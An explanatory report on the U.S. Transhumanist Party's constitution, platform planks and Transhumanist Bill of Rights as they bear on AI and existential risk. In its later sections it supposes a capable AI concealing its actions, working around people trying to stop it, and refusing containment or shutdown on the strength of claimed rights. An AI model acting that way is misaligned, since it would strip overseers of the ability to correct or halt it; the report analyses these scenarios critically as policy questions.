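# The U.S. Transhumanist Party's Platform and Constitution on Artificial Intelligence and Existential Risk

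## What is the U.S. Transhumanist Party, and how does it adopt its positions?

The U.S. Transhumanist Party (USTP) is a small American political party that wants science, medicine and technology at the centre of politics. It is named after transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. The movement is older than the party. In *The Transhumanist Declaration*, Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998) expected science and technology to affect humanity profoundly, and envisaged "broadening human potential by overcoming aging" and other limits. The board of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation, adopted a revised version in 2009.

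Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. The usual examples are nuclear war, an engineered plague, and an AI system beyond human control. The subject is awkward for a party that wants technology to move faster, since some of the worst risks come from technology. The USTP has nonetheless written the reduction of existential risk into the one part of its constitution that no vote can change.

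### Founding, leadership and size

Zoltan Istvan, a journalist and author, founded the party on 7 October 2014, according to the calendar on his online copy of its original website. In Motherboard's *Revolutionary Politics Are Necessary for Transhumanism to Succeed* (2016), he explained that transhumanism had lacked organisations with "political emphasis and legal bite", and that he had meant the party to fill that gap. He was its first chairman and its 2016 presidential candidate. Scientific American's *Turned off by Trump and Clinton?* described him that year as wanting to spend less money on war and more on defeating death. No state put him on the ballot, and he received 95 write-in votes.

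As the campaign ended, Istvan gave up the chair and chose Gennady Stolyarov II, an actuary and libertarian writer in Nevada, as his successor. Stolyarov took over on 17 November 2016 and still holds the post. In *U.S. Transhumanist Party Chairman's Anniversary Message*, Stolyarov (2017) recalled that he was thinking of leaving the United States when Istvan offered him the position and asked him to stay for at least six months. "One does not get handed leadership of a political party often", he remarked. Membership votes began later, under Stolyarov.

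The party had about 880 members in May 2018 and reached 1,000 on 7 July 2018. According to the breakdown it published then, 704 of them could vote in the United States. The party calls the other 296 allied members. By October 2019 it claimed more than 1,600 members in all. Joining is free wherever a person lives, so these figures are a weak guide to how many people are active.

The Nevada Transhumanist Party, a state affiliate that Stolyarov also leads, offers allied membership as well. Its *Constitution and Bylaws* (2015) opens this membership to any being that can reason logically and express political opinions, including sentient artificial intellects, if any are discovered, and intelligent extraterrestrials.

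The USTP holds no seat in Congress or in any state legislature. Its later presidential nominees, Charlie Kam in 2020 and Tom Ross in 2024, had no ballot access in any state. Its leaders do not measure success mainly by electoral results. The party says it cares more about reforms that improve people's lives than about beating an opposing side. *The United States Transhumanist Party and the Politics of Abundance* (Stolyarov, 2019) likewise describes a party that works by influencing public opinion in favour of emerging technologies.

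The party can point to at least one result. In 2019 the Nevada legislature was considering Assembly Bill 226, which at one stage would have banned even voluntary microchip implants. In *Progress in the Politics of Abundance*, Stolyarov (2019) counted the bill's amendment as a success for the party, reporting that legislators limited the ban to coerced implants after Anastasia Synn testified against it. Stolyarov is the party's chairman, and other people may have pressed for the same change. Still, the episode gives a fair idea of the scale on which the party operates. It has no legislators of its own, so it mostly offers written positions, and their standing depends a good deal on who agreed to them.

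### What each document is for

Those positions appear in three documents. The constitution is the party's internal law. The USTP adopted the current version under Stolyarov, after the 2016 election, and it opens with three principles called the Core Ideals.

The platform is a list of planks, which are numbered policy positions on subjects ranging from drug laws to artificial intelligence. It is the longest of the texts and the easiest to change.

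The Transhumanist Bill of Rights declares the rights of humans and other "sentient entities", including digital intelligences. Istvan wrote the first version. According to Fuller (2016), in *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism*, it had six articles and was presented at the Capitol in Washington on 14 December 2015. In Motherboard, Istvan called the delivery partly an act of civil disobedience. Members have since voted to expand the text.

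No legislature has enacted the Bill of Rights, and so far its practical use has been as a standard for judging other measures. When Nevadans voted on a ballot question that would forbid governments to deny rights on grounds such as race or sex, a commentary on The Rational Argumentator, Stolyarov's website, compared the question with the Bill's longer list of protected attributes, which includes "biological or non-biological origins". The ballot question covered only some of that list, but the commentary called it "a step in the correct direction".

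### The Core Ideals

Article I, Section I of the USTP constitution lists the party's three Core Ideals. The first is support for "significant life extension achieved through the progress of science and technology". The second is support for a "cultural, societal, and political atmosphere" that is "informed and animated by reason, science, and secular values". The third is support for efforts to use "science, technology, and rational discourse" to "reduce and eliminate various existential ...".

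Members cannot amend any of these. They can add, reword or repeal planks, but even if a majority repealed every plank on existential risk, the party's commitment on the subject would formally remain. Nor could a majority frightened by new technology drop life extension from the party's purposes in the name of safety.

It is unclear how much the lock protects, because the third ideal is worded so broadly. It names no hazard, including AI, and sets no level of risk at which research should stop. Members could cite it to support halting the most powerful AI systems or building them sooner as a defence against disease. The three ideals are also unranked, so when faster medical progress and greater safety conflict, the choice between them has to be made in the planks.

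The lock on the Core Ideals also does not extend to state parties, which can evidently share the national party's name and general purpose without adopting its exact text. At its first leadership meeting, in January 2018, the California Transhumanist Party presented three Core Ideals of its own, which Stolyarov described as modified versions of the national ones.

### How a plank is adopted

Members propose wordings for planks, and the party then holds an electronic vote in which each member ranks the options. If no option has a majority of first choices, the option with the fewest votes is eliminated and its votes pass to the next choice on each ballot. This repeats until one option has a majority. The USTP says it was the first party in the United States to use this method in its internal ballots. It also wants ranked voting in public elections.

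Suppose 100 members rank three options for a plank. Wording A is the first choice of 40, wording B is the first choice of 35, and 25 would rather have no plank. "No plank" has the fewest first-choice votes, so it is eliminated. Of its 25 voters, 20 ranked B second and 5 ranked A second, so B wins by 55 to 45. If the party had counted only first choices, A would have won with 40 votes, even though 60 members preferred something else.

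A method like this favours wordings that people outside the original camp can accept, which suits a party that calls itself a "big tent" and has libertarians, socialists and progressives among its members. But it can also adopt a plank that most voters would rather do without. In the same example, the 40 members who put A first also have second choices, but these are never counted because A is never eliminated. If all 40 would prefer no plank to B, then 65 of the 100 voters prefer no plank to B, yet B still becomes party policy. Adoption therefore shows that a plank beat a particular set of rivals in a particular order of elimination. Most voters may have wanted the party to take the position, but the result alone does not prove it.

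The USTP wrote most of its present platform in less than a year. It adopted 82 planks through six votes in 2017, held in January, February, March, May, June and November. That is about 14 planks per vote, which is a lot of policy for a volunteer electorate to consider at once. The number of planks doesn't show how many members voted or how close the results were, but the membership figures suggest an upper limit on turnout. The party had about 880 members in May 2018, after all six votes, and its membership was growing, so it probably had fewer when it adopted most of the platform, and fewer still took part unless every member voted.

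Voting has also been fairly open. Before the 2019 presidential primary, Stolyarov invited people to join "no matter where you reside" and announced that anyone who did so by 22 September could take part. If platform votes follow the same practice, nearly three in ten of the people entitled to vote on the party's proposals for American law in mid-2018 had no vote in American elections. This makes some sense for an organisation that mainly tries to change opinion, and existential risks cross borders. But a USTP plank is poor evidence of what any body of American voters would support, because it reflects the views of a self-selected and partly international group of enthusiasts.

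*Against Hypocrisy*, an essay by a critic of one plank, describes the whole platform as the product of member votes since 2017 and notes that new votes can revise it. That plank, Section XL, opposes intolerant doctrines and gives Stalinism and Maoism as examples. The essay argues that a "big tent" party should not single out communist doctrines while passing over the record of capitalist states, and it asks the party to remove the two examples. Critics of the platform's treatment of AI can likewise propose new wording and try to win a vote, as long as their proposal does not change the Core Ideals.

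### Before 2017, and in Nevada

The party had nothing like this under Istvan. It chose its first officers in December 2014, and those officers voted to make Istvan the presidential candidate. A company, Transhumanist National Committee LLC, operated the party. The platform on the old website served both the party and Istvan's campaign, and Istvan still calls it his own 20-point plan. A former board member complained of having had no part in the platform.

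Istvan wrote openly in Motherboard that, under his care, the party "was not concerned much about laws, membership, rules, etiquette". He tried to register it with the Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance, but an official turned him down, explaining that recognition required state parties, declared candidates and funded bank accounts. Istvan threw away the commission's manual. At the time, the party was receiving about $150 a month in donations.

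Istvan argued that the party was a revolutionary vehicle whose overriding purpose was to conquer death, and that its legitimacy came from its supporters and their actions, regardless of what an agency might certify. When a 2015 petition asked transhumanists to disavow his candidacy, he pointed out that its organisers had cut their target from 1,000 signatures to 100, and he took this as proof that most of the movement was not against him. The inference is weak, because people who did not sign may have been indifferent or may never have seen the petition, and neither would mean that they had agreed to a platform. The party's positions before 2017 are best read as Istvan's own.

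The Nevada party is stranger, because its chief executive, Stolyarov, also presides over the national votes. Article VII of its constitution leaves amendments to his "sole discretion". He holds office for life unless he resigns, in which case he appoints his successor. He can also issue platform statements with the same standing as the platform sections in the constitution. Members may send suggestions, which he or a delegate assesses. The constitution's stated reason for concentrating power, at least over the choice of candidates, is efficiency, because one decision-maker can prevent two members from running for the same office.

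Stolyarov has used the power freely, adding 26 sections to the Nevada platform in August 2020, many of them about the COVID-19 pandemic, for a total of 85. The national party needed six rounds of voting to reach 82 planks. The Nevada text is therefore good evidence of what the USTP's chairman believes, but no evidence of what its members have voted for.

The two sets of texts overlap, however. The national plank that *Against Hypocrisy* attacks shares long stretches of wording with a section from the Nevada Transhumanist Party. The Nevada party adopted that section in October 2015 through a statement by its chief executive, more than a year before the first national platform vote. National members had the final say on the plank, but the shared wording came from Nevada, where only Stolyarov had to approve it.

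## What do the constitution and platform say about AI, and how do they weigh risk against freedom of research?

The national and Nevada platforms also overlap on AI. In a summary of its platform, the U.S. Transhumanist Party lists sixteen emerging technologies that it supports, with artificial intelligence eighth, and Section XVII of the Nevada constitution lists the same sixteen in the same order. But the two parties number their planks differently. Nevada's Section XXXVI is about existential risk, whereas the national Section XXXVI quoted in *U.S. Transhumanist Party and Nevada Transhumanist Party Positions on 2024 Nevada Ballot* (Stolyarov, 2024) is about sales tax. The Nevada planks on AI, weapons and research date from 2015 to 2020. A position that appears only in the Nevada planks is Stolyarov's, not the national members'.

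### Support for AI and for free research

In Section XVII, the Nevada Transhumanist Party supports every emerging technology with "the potential to improve the human condition", a standard almost any technology meets. Its list requires nuclear power to be "safe" and genetic modification to be "beneficial", but places no condition on AI.

The principle behind the list is in Section III, where the party calls for "maximum individual liberty to engage in scientific and technological innovation". It wants research on disease, ageing and human augmentation to be lawful, and the products to be available to everyone, as long as nobody is physically harmed without consent or defrauded.

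This consent rule works well when the people who take a risk also bear it, but less well when a few researchers expose millions of strangers to a small chance of disaster. If an experiment has a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe, the rule gives no clear ground for stopping it beforehand, because it will probably harm nobody. If it does go wrong, it is too late to ask for consent. The party could fix this by counting a serious risk as a harm in itself, but someone would then have to decide how much risk is serious, and the party has not done so.

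Under Section LII, the Nevada party would also bar political parties from drawing voting districts and give the job to an automated system, such as an AI designed for it. The attraction is that politicians could no longer draw maps to protect their own seats. But a program that draws maps needs a goal, and people disagree about what makes a map fair. Some want compact districts, some want to keep towns whole, and others want each party's share of seats to match its share of votes. These goals often conflict, so whoever chooses between them decides much of the result. The plank doesn't specify who would make that choice or who would check the map.

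### What the party would ban

In Section XXVIII, from October 2015, the Nevada party holds that the "vast majority of technologies" are beneficial and a minority harmful. Its examples of harmful ones include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, and airport X-ray body scanners, but not AI. Even for harmful technologies, the party opposes only the "application, when it results in detrimental consequences", which seems to leave people free to develop a dangerous technology until its use causes harm.

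The party is stricter about pathogens. It opposes engineering new active pathogens, or reviving extinct ones, "whose spread might not be able to be contained" in a laboratory. The word "might" means the party objects even without proof that a pathogen would escape. In the national summary, the party also opposes engineering new pathogens, so this position does not rest on Stolyarov's authority alone.

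The strictest plank on AI is Nevada's Section LX, from August 2020. In it the party opposes developing or deploying any weapon that can kill or injure people without "an explicit command by a human being" in every specific instance. That person must be closely familiar with the military situation, so a general's advance approval of a list of targets would not be enough. The party also supports the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants to outlaw such weapons. Read literally, the plank also covers many older weapons that don't use AI, including landmines, because they can kill without a human command in each instance.

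Section LX is about who should decide to kill, and it has little direct bearing on an AI system that writes software or designs drugs. But it shows that the party is willing to prohibit a kind of AI system during development, before it has harmed anyone. National members may have taken the same view. Stolyarov added a plank on artificial wombs to the Nevada text on the same day, and the national platform has a plank with the same wording. This makes it plausible that the national platform also has a matching weapons plank, but doesn't prove it.

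The national party supports complete nuclear disarmament, "even if unilateral", which is further than most disarmament campaigners go. It therefore rejects, at least for nuclear weapons, the usual objection to giving up a powerful technology, which is that rivals will keep it.

### Medicine, implants and pandemics

In medicine the party usually wants fewer restrictions. Nevada's Section LVI would let patients buy treatments that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved. A strong warning label, perhaps with a signed consent form, could replace approval. The Nevada party argues that many treatments take 10 to 15 years to win approval, so the change could bring indefinite life extension forward by more than a decade. The national party takes a similar view. *A Cult of Technoscience?* (Huber 2020), a study of the American and German transhumanist parties' programmes, reports that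 the USTP's 2017 constitution calls the FDA's conduct a "moral travesty" and demands that experimental research on curing disease and augmenting the body be legalised.

In August 2020 the Nevada party added a more radical plank, Section LXXXV, which would replace the FDA with a "Radical Life Extension Administration". The new agency would let companies sell any potential treatment that had passed "affordable safety testing at a reasonably acceptable threshold", so they would no longer have to prove that a treatment works.

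That is a weakness by the party's own standards, because consent means little when neither the patient nor the seller knows what a drug does. The Nevada party replies, correctly, that earlier sales would produce data sooner, but data from paying customers are hard to interpret. Without a comparison group, nobody can easily tell whether patients recovered because of the drug or would have recovered anyway.

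The principle of consent is much clearer when applied to implants. Nevada legislators, for example, narrowed Assembly Bill 226 to cover only coerced microchipping. Stolyarov (2019), in *The Rational Argumentator's Seventeenth Anniversary Manifesto*, credited the change to the Cyborg and Transhumanist Forum, which he co-hosted at the legislature that May. The result is just what Section III calls for, because people can choose to have a chip at their own risk and the law protects everyone else from coercion.

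The same principle explains most of the bans, since people do not consent to being shot by a drone or infected with an engineered virus. A party could, without contradiction, let adults take experimental drugs and still forbid a laboratory to create a new plague.

The Nevada plank on COVID-19 research does not fit this pattern. In Section LXXII, also from August 2020, the party wanted research on cures and vaccines to proceed "with no barriers, subject to the researchers' expression of ethical intentions", and wanted governments to immediately waive or repeal any regulation that would slow the work. A laboratory might plan to make a more contagious coronavirus to test a vaccine against it. Under Section XXVIII, the party would oppose the experiment if the virus might escape. Under Section LXXII, it would remove the safety rules that inspectors could use to stop the experiment, leaving only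 the researchers' word that they mean well, which would not prevent an accidental escape. The Nevada constitution has no rule for such conflicts, except that the chief executive can decide any question about the party's official positions.

Section LXIII has a similar gap. The Nevada party wants any educational institution that takes federal money to publish all its federally funded research free online. This would help other scientists and the taxpayers who paid for the work. But the section makes no exception for dangerous findings, such as a method for making a pathogen more contagious. The party concedes in Section XXVIII that people cannot "un-learn" the knowledge behind dangerous technologies, which is a good reason to consider the risks before publishing it.

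### The argument for protective technology

The Nevada party has a separate plank on existential risk, Section XXXVI, which Stolyarov added in June 2018. The party encourages "every reasonable precaution" against existential risks to sentient life. It acknowledges that some of these risks arise from technology but says that many come from nature. It expects the strongest safeguards against both to come from "responsible development of protective technologies that empower rational and moral beings".

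The implied reasoning is that an asteroid or a supervolcano could wipe out even a society that had never built a computer. Stopping technological development now would avoid the dangers of future inventions, but it would leave people without a sure way to deflect an asteroid. Because stopping is dangerous too, precaution has to involve more than that.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to halt all technology, but few people do, and most disputes concern one technology at a time. The argument works best when the protection and the danger are separate. A telescope that finds asteroids, for example, does not make impacts more likely. AI is a harder case because a system that can design a vaccine against any plague may also be able to design the plague, or may escape its developers' control. When the protective technology is itself a source of risk, the existence of natural risks is not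 enough to decide whether to build it. The decision also depends on how large the risks are and how much harm waiting would do.

Suppose, for illustration, that natural threats have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity in any century, and that a powerful AI system would remove that danger completely but has a 1 in 100 chance of causing extinction when its developers first switch it on. Waiting ten years would add about a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction from natural threats. The risk from the AI system is a thousand times larger, so waiting would be safer if ten years of safety research lowered that risk by more than a thousandth, from 1 per cent to below 0.999 per cent.

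A supporter of the plank could reasonably answer that delay also leaves people exposed to man-made dangers besides AI. If nuclear war and engineered plagues together carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year, and AI would prevent them, ten years of delay would carry about a 1 in 100 chance of extinction, the same as the risk from the AI system itself. The case for hurrying then depends on how large these other risks are and whether AI would reduce them. It could easily make them worse. The Nevada party's emphasis on nature does not help answer either question. A supporter could also point to the people who will die of disease and ageing during the delay. Those deaths matter a great deal to a party devoted to life extension, but they are a different kind of loss from extinction.

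Much therefore depends on the word "responsible" in Section XXXVI, which the party does not define. The party has been far more specific about pandemics. The Nevada planks of August 2020 include stockpiles of protective equipment, a new hospital for every 50,000 people, and an international package of supplies for containing an outbreak abroad. They contain no comparable measures for AI, such as safety tests before release, funding for research on controlling AI systems, or a plan for an accident.

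In a 2022 essay on the danger of nuclear war over Ukraine, *2022: The Year of the Great Filter*, Stolyarov wrote that AI and nanotechnology "will never pose the same existential risk as nuclear weapons". He argued that these technologies work in more sophisticated ways, so a disaster would need a longer chain of events, with more points at which people could step in. He called nuclear weapons "dumb" and destructive, and said future AI would be "smart" and therefore safer. He also expected future technologies to avert asteroids, supervolcanoes and the unforeseen effects of other technologies. This was a personal essay that members did not vote on.

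The argument about chains of events is reasonable for ordinary accidents. If people have ten independent chances to stop a disaster, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, the disaster gets past all ten only about 3 per cent of the time. But if one mistake defeats every safeguard at once, it gets past them 70 per cent of the time. Trusting a system that conceals what it is doing would be such a mistake. Unlike a nuclear warhead, a capable AI system might conceal what it is doing and work around the people trying to stop it, so its being "smart" counts against Stolyarov's conclusion at least as much as for it.

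A more philosophical argument leads to a similar optimism. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk. On this approach, a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, and failing to reach it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Anyone who accepts that definition will find it very hard to support a lasting ban on a powerful technology, because the ban would count as a catastrophe. The party's third Core Ideal concerns risks to the human species and Section XXXVI concerns risks to sentient life, but neither counts slow progress as a catastrophe, so a member can support a long delay without contradicting them.

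### The military as a possible ally

The Nevada party would offset public spending on protective technology with cuts to the large American military budget. Under Section XVI, any increase in public funding for disease research would come with a larger cut in military spending, and Section XIII has a similar rule for civilian space programmes. The party's reason is that cancer, heart disease and other illnesses kill far more Americans than terrorists or foreign governments do.

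This argument is sound for ordinary deaths, but it is a poor guide to existential risk. A government that sets its budget by counting past deaths will spend nothing on preventing a catastrophe that has never happened and would happen only once, such as a full-scale nuclear war. Cutting the military budget might still reduce the danger of war, but that needs a separate argument.

In *Does This Pro-science Party Deserve Our Votes?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017), the sociologist Steve Fuller criticised the party's attitude to the military, in particular Istvan's view of the armed forces as a drain on money for research into immortality. Fuller replied that immortality amounts to invulnerability, and that making invulnerability a goal of public policy invites military thinking about how to achieve it and how an enemy might undermine it. He pointed to recent mission statements from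 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, that stressed the need to synchronise human biology with technology. He thought they could easily serve as background to the Transhumanist Bill of Rights. He also observed that a virus can now attack either a body or a computer, which brings personal and national security closer together.

Fuller's case for the Defense Department as an ally extends naturally to existential risk, though he did not make that argument himself. An agency that prepares for biological and digital attacks might also work on the worst of them. But the Pentagon maintains the nuclear arsenal that the national party wants to abolish, and it would probably buy the autonomous weapons that the Nevada party wants to ban. The party could work with DARPA on vaccines or computer security and still oppose those weapons. If Fuller is right,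 the party's main mistake is to treat military research as money lost to science.

The party acknowledged the essay in *U.S. Transhumanist Party Discussed* (Stolyarov, 2017). Stolyarov told readers that it contained "both positive discussion and critiques" and quoted the passage in which Fuller credits Istvan with a "clear vision", but he did not answer the point about defence. The following year he added another Nevada plank, Section LIV, in favour of lower military spending, so the criticism does not seem to have changed his mind.

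### Would the party support a ban on superintelligence?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories wanted the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. The planks are older than this call and do not mention superintelligence, so applying them to the call is a matter of interpretation.

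The party's rule on pathogens is the best precedent for a ban on superintelligence. The party opposes making a germ that might escape, even if the researchers mean well and the work could be useful. Supporters of a ban have a similar fear that superintelligence's developers would be unable to contain it. The Nevada party's weapons plank shows that it is prepared to stop the development of an AI system as well as its use. The national party's nuclear policy also weakens the common objection that a rival country would go ahead anyway.

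The unconditional support for AI and the general preference for opposing harmful uses of technologies rather than the technologies themselves count against a ban. Opponents of a ban could also cite Section XL of the national platform, the plank that *Against Hypocrisy* attacks, because it condemns doctrines that result in the "suppression of technological advancement". This last objection is weak because the party itself wants to suppress some kinds of research on pathogens, so it can hardly believe that every restriction on technology is intolerant.

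The texts do not rule out a temporary ban, and a member's view of it should depend mostly on whether superintelligence endangers everyone, like an escaped virus, or only those who choose to use it, like an unapproved medicine. In the first case, the consent rule favours waiting. Stolyarov's 2022 essay suggests that he would see much less danger than the signatories do and would probably oppose the ban, but national members have not committed themselves to his estimate.

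The party would find the demand for public support harder to accept than the demand for safety. In Section III, the Nevada party treats research as an individual liberty, with limits only for physical harm and fraud. If scientists agreed that a superintelligent system was safe, neither limit would apply, and a majority's dislike of the project would not justify forbidding it. The signatories could answer that even a safe superintelligence would change the lives of people who never asked for it, but Section III has no provision for that complaint.

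## What rights and duties does the party propose for AI?

The platform treats AI mainly as a technology that people build and use. In the Transhumanist Bill of Rights, the party also considers AI systems that might be persons, with claims against the people who built them. Both ideas go back to the original party website. The first of the 20 points in Istvan's platform called for laying the groundwork for conscious robots' rights, and the third listed AI first among existential risks, before plagues and asteroids.

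### From six articles to 43

Istvan's first version of the Transhumanist Bill of Rights, from December 2015, fits on one page. In the HuffPost article *Immortality Bus Delivers Newly Created Transhumanist Bill of Rights*, he recounted reading it aloud on the steps of the Capitol, sticking it to the building and taking a copy to the office of Barbara Boxer, then a senator for California. Article 1 entitles humans, "sentient artificial intelligences", cyborgs and other advanced life forms to use science and technology to end involuntary suffering, improve themselves and live indefinitely. Article 3 adds morphological freedom, the right to alter one's own body or intelligence as long as it doesn't hurt anyone else. Fuller traced the ideas behind the Bill to Norbert Wiener's work on cybernetics, which described humans, animals and machines in the same terms.

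Party members proposed wording for the next two versions of the Transhumanist Bill of Rights and chose among the proposals by ranked-preference vote. Wired reprinted version 2.0 in August 2018, and version 3.0, with 43 articles, followed in December. According to the *Transhumanist Bill of Rights* page on Zoltan Istvan's website, people can have a say in the text every few years.

In a 2019 essay for Quartz, Istvan wrote that a major goal of such documents is to get transhumanist rights into the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. Members had already borrowed from the Declaration. Version 2.0 incorporates all its rights by reference, and Article XXV of version 3.0 repeats its ban on slavery almost word for word, changing "no one" to "no sentient entity".

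### Who counts as a sentient entity?

Istvan did not define "sentient". In version 2.0, members listed the "sentient entities" they had in mind: humans, including genetically modified ones; cyborgs; "digital intelligences"; animals and plants enhanced until they can think; and other advanced sapient life forms. The entry for machines drops Istvan's word "sentient". The heading probably still implies it, but that makes the definition circular, because a digital intelligence then counts as a sentient entity only if it is sentient. If the entry is instead read literally, it could cover a chess program.

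In addition to its list, Version 3.0 ranks sentience on seven levels and gives rights only to entities at level 5 or above. The main criterion for level 5 is that the entity is "lucid", meaning that it is aware of its own awareness. For example, an animal in pain is aware of the pain, while a person who wonders whether the pain is worse than yesterday is also aware of being aware of it.

There is a reason to draw the line at lucidity. Article I entitles sentient entities to their rights "to the extent of their individual decisions", in a passage from an earlier party statement reproduced in *U.S. Transhumanist Party and Nevada Transhumanist Party Positions* (Stolyarov, 2024). A being that cannot reflect on its own situation can hardly decide which rights to use. But lucidity is a poor threshold for protection from suffering, since a being could suffer a great deal without reflecting on it.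 An AI system at level 4 that felt something like pain would have no right under the Bill to have it stopped.

### A chatbot, an infant and a self-aware machine

A present-day chatbot can discuss its own awareness at length when asked, but this is weak evidence of lucidity. Its developers trained it on text in which people describe their inner lives, and it could imitate those descriptions without having an inner life. SCL's *The Rights of Sentient Machines*, a legal article from March 2026, has its own demanding definition of a sentient machine, which must be aware of itself, of the person it is dealing with and of its existence in the world. The article concludes that current AI does not meet this definition. If that is right, a chatbot falls short of level 5 too.

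The moral status of AI is still disputed in 2026, however, and could have a basis other than lucidity. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman allow that digital minds might be sentient or sapient, or have some other claim to a degree of moral or political status.

The chatbot would do better under the party's membership rule. The national constitution, like Nevada's, lets any being join as an allied member if it can reason and has political views to express. A chatbot can produce both arguments and opinions, so its application would depend on whether it is a "being". In practice the party would reject it, because Stolyarov told readers that the party verifies its voters and keeps out "non-sentient bots", though he did not explain how it would recognise a sentient one.

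Michael Cook, the editor of MercatorNet, complained in *Do transhumanists need a bill of rights?* that version 2.0 appeared to leave out babies and people with severe brain damage. He was wrong about version 2.0, which lists human beings first and without further conditions, but his complaint is stronger against version 3.0. A newborn gives no sign of being aware of its own awareness, so if the threshold applies to everyone, newborns have no rights. If humans are exempt, they hold rights because of their species while machines have to qualify, which seems to conflict with Article I's promise to ignore "biological or non-biological origins". The party could say that infants count because they will become lucid, but then a half-trained AI system might count for the same reason.

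A self-aware AI would pass the "lucid" threshold by definition, but it would struggle to prove that it was self-aware. Examiners could question the system, but a good imitator would give the same answers. They could study its internal workings, but scientists do not agree on what awareness would look like there. The people best placed to investigate would also have a stake in the result, since a company could no longer treat its product as property if it turned out to be lucid. Examiners who wrongly denied that the system was lucid would leave a person in slavery, while those who wrongly accepted that it was could give legal protection to a dangerous program that could have been switched off without harming it.

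### The duty to prevent "rogue artificial intelligence"

Under Article 4 of Istvan's version, humans, sentient AIs, cyborgs and other advanced life forms "will take every reasonable precaution to prevent existential risk", and the first example is "rogue artificial intelligence". Sentient AIs therefore have a duty to help guard against rogue AI. Version 3.0 keeps a similar duty, requiring sentient entities to protect themselves against existential risk.

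An AI system with no awareness could be just as dangerous as one with awareness, but it would have neither rights nor duties under the Bill. The humans involved would be responsible for taking precautions, and they could switch the system off without wronging it.

Istvan took a narrow view of reasonable precautions. In a HuffPost article about calls for a moratorium on gene editing, he opposed scientific moratoriums except where research is "directly and obviously harming people today". Applied to AI, this standard, like the Nevada party's consent rule, would allow a pause in research only after it had harmed people. Tests and monitoring would still be acceptable, as long as the research could continue.

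Version 2.0 also contains a right that is in tension with the duty. Under Article XII, reproductive freedom includes the creation of "benevolent artificial general intelligence", meaning a well-disposed AI system that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. Since governments do not test couples before they have a child, a developer could cite Article XII against a law that required safety tests. But the comparison with reproduction is odd, because an unsafe AI system could endanger humanity in a way that a badly raised child does not. A regulator could also reply that the article protects only benevolent systems, and that nobody knows whether a system is benevolent without testing it. This seems the better reading, since otherwise a developer could claim the right merely by hoping that the system would be benevolent.

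### Can an AI hold rights and still be a hazard?

Humans often have rights and pose a danger to others at the same time. Courts imprison violent people, and health officials quarantine travellers who may carry an infection, but neither group loses all its rights. Quarantine is the closer model for AI because officials impose it before any harm occurs and without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. But officials know roughly when to lift a quarantine because they know how long an infection lasts. Developers have no comparable point at which they could be sure that a powerful AI was safe to release.

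If an AI system were lucid, the Bill could prohibit the usual methods of controlling it, which include copying it for testing, retraining it and shutting it down. Version 2.0 grants all sentient entities "equal and total access to any universal rights to life", which would conflict with a permanent shutdown. Cook noted that it also forbids cloning a person without permission, so developers might need the AI's consent to copy it. Retraining would alter the AI's mind, and morphological freedom reserves such changes to the AI itself. The same freedom would let it make itself more intelligent, provided that this hurt nobody. But an AI that repeatedly improved itself could become too capable for its developers to control before it had hurt anyone.

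The ban on slavery would also make AI work a problem. When Stolyarov applied the ban to prison labour, he pointed out that it has no exceptions, so a company that sold a lucid AI's services without its agreement would break it. The company might train the AI to agree, or even to decline all its rights, since Article I lets individuals choose whether to use them. The party would have to decide whether such consent is valid before the article could protect many machines.

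Article X of version 3.0 makes general safety rules harder to justify because it includes a duty "to treat all sapients as individuals" instead of sorting them into arbitrary groups. A law that confined every AI system because AI is dangerous would clearly breach this duty, but a law that confined any system able to break into computers and copy itself would be easier to defend, because it would respond to what each system can do.

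The best argument that the Bill is consistent starts from Article 4, which requires a sentient AI to take every reasonable precaution against rogue AI. Because the AI cannot be certain that its own aims are sound, it should accept monitoring, tests, and perhaps a temporary shutdown. By imposing these measures, its developers would be holding it to a duty it already had. This argument works for a cooperative AI, but a rogue AI ignores such duties, so its developers would need the authority to override its rights.

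The Universal Declaration helps somewhat, because it allows laws to limit rights in order to protect the rights of others. A legislature could use this to authorise containment, with a hearing and regular reviews. But Istvan's six articles have no order of priority, and the later ban on slavery is absolute, so the text itself does not settle what to do with a lucid AI that refuses to be contained.

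### The objections of Smith and Cook

Wesley J. Smith, a lawyer at the Discovery Institute's Center on Human Exceptionalism, attacked version 2.0 of the Transhumanist Bill of Rights in his American Spectator article *The Transhumanist Bill of Wrongs*. He argued it would ruin any country that adopted it. Governments would have to treat ageing as a disease, and all sentient entities, including machines, would receive health care and an unconditional basic income. Cook also predicted bankruptcy.

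The party has a partial answer on health care. Article VII of version 3.0 lets private providers, governments or both supply it, so public money need not pay for all of it. The basic income is harder to defend, and machines add to the difficulty because they can multiply so quickly. Suppose the income is $1,000 a month and a lucid AI uses its reproductive freedom to make a million copies of itself. If each copy is a sentient entity, the copies would cost $1 billion a month, and the AI could double that the next day. This illustrates why Bostrom and Shulman warn against simply applying human norms to digital minds.

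Smith's deeper objection is that people have rights solely because they are human, and that the Bill would "shatter human exceptionalism" by giving the same rights to machines. Some of the consequences he feared do not follow. The Bill would not end medical research on animals, for example, because the only animals it covers are enhanced ones, not ordinary laboratory mice. His suggestion that the law might forbid people to unplug a self-aware computer is more plausible.

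A supporter of the Bill could ask Smith why species should matter if a machine had the same inner life as a person. In his essay, Smith appeals only to the Western moral tradition. But his view has a practical advantage over version 3.0 because it protects every infant without anyone having to measure the infant's awareness.

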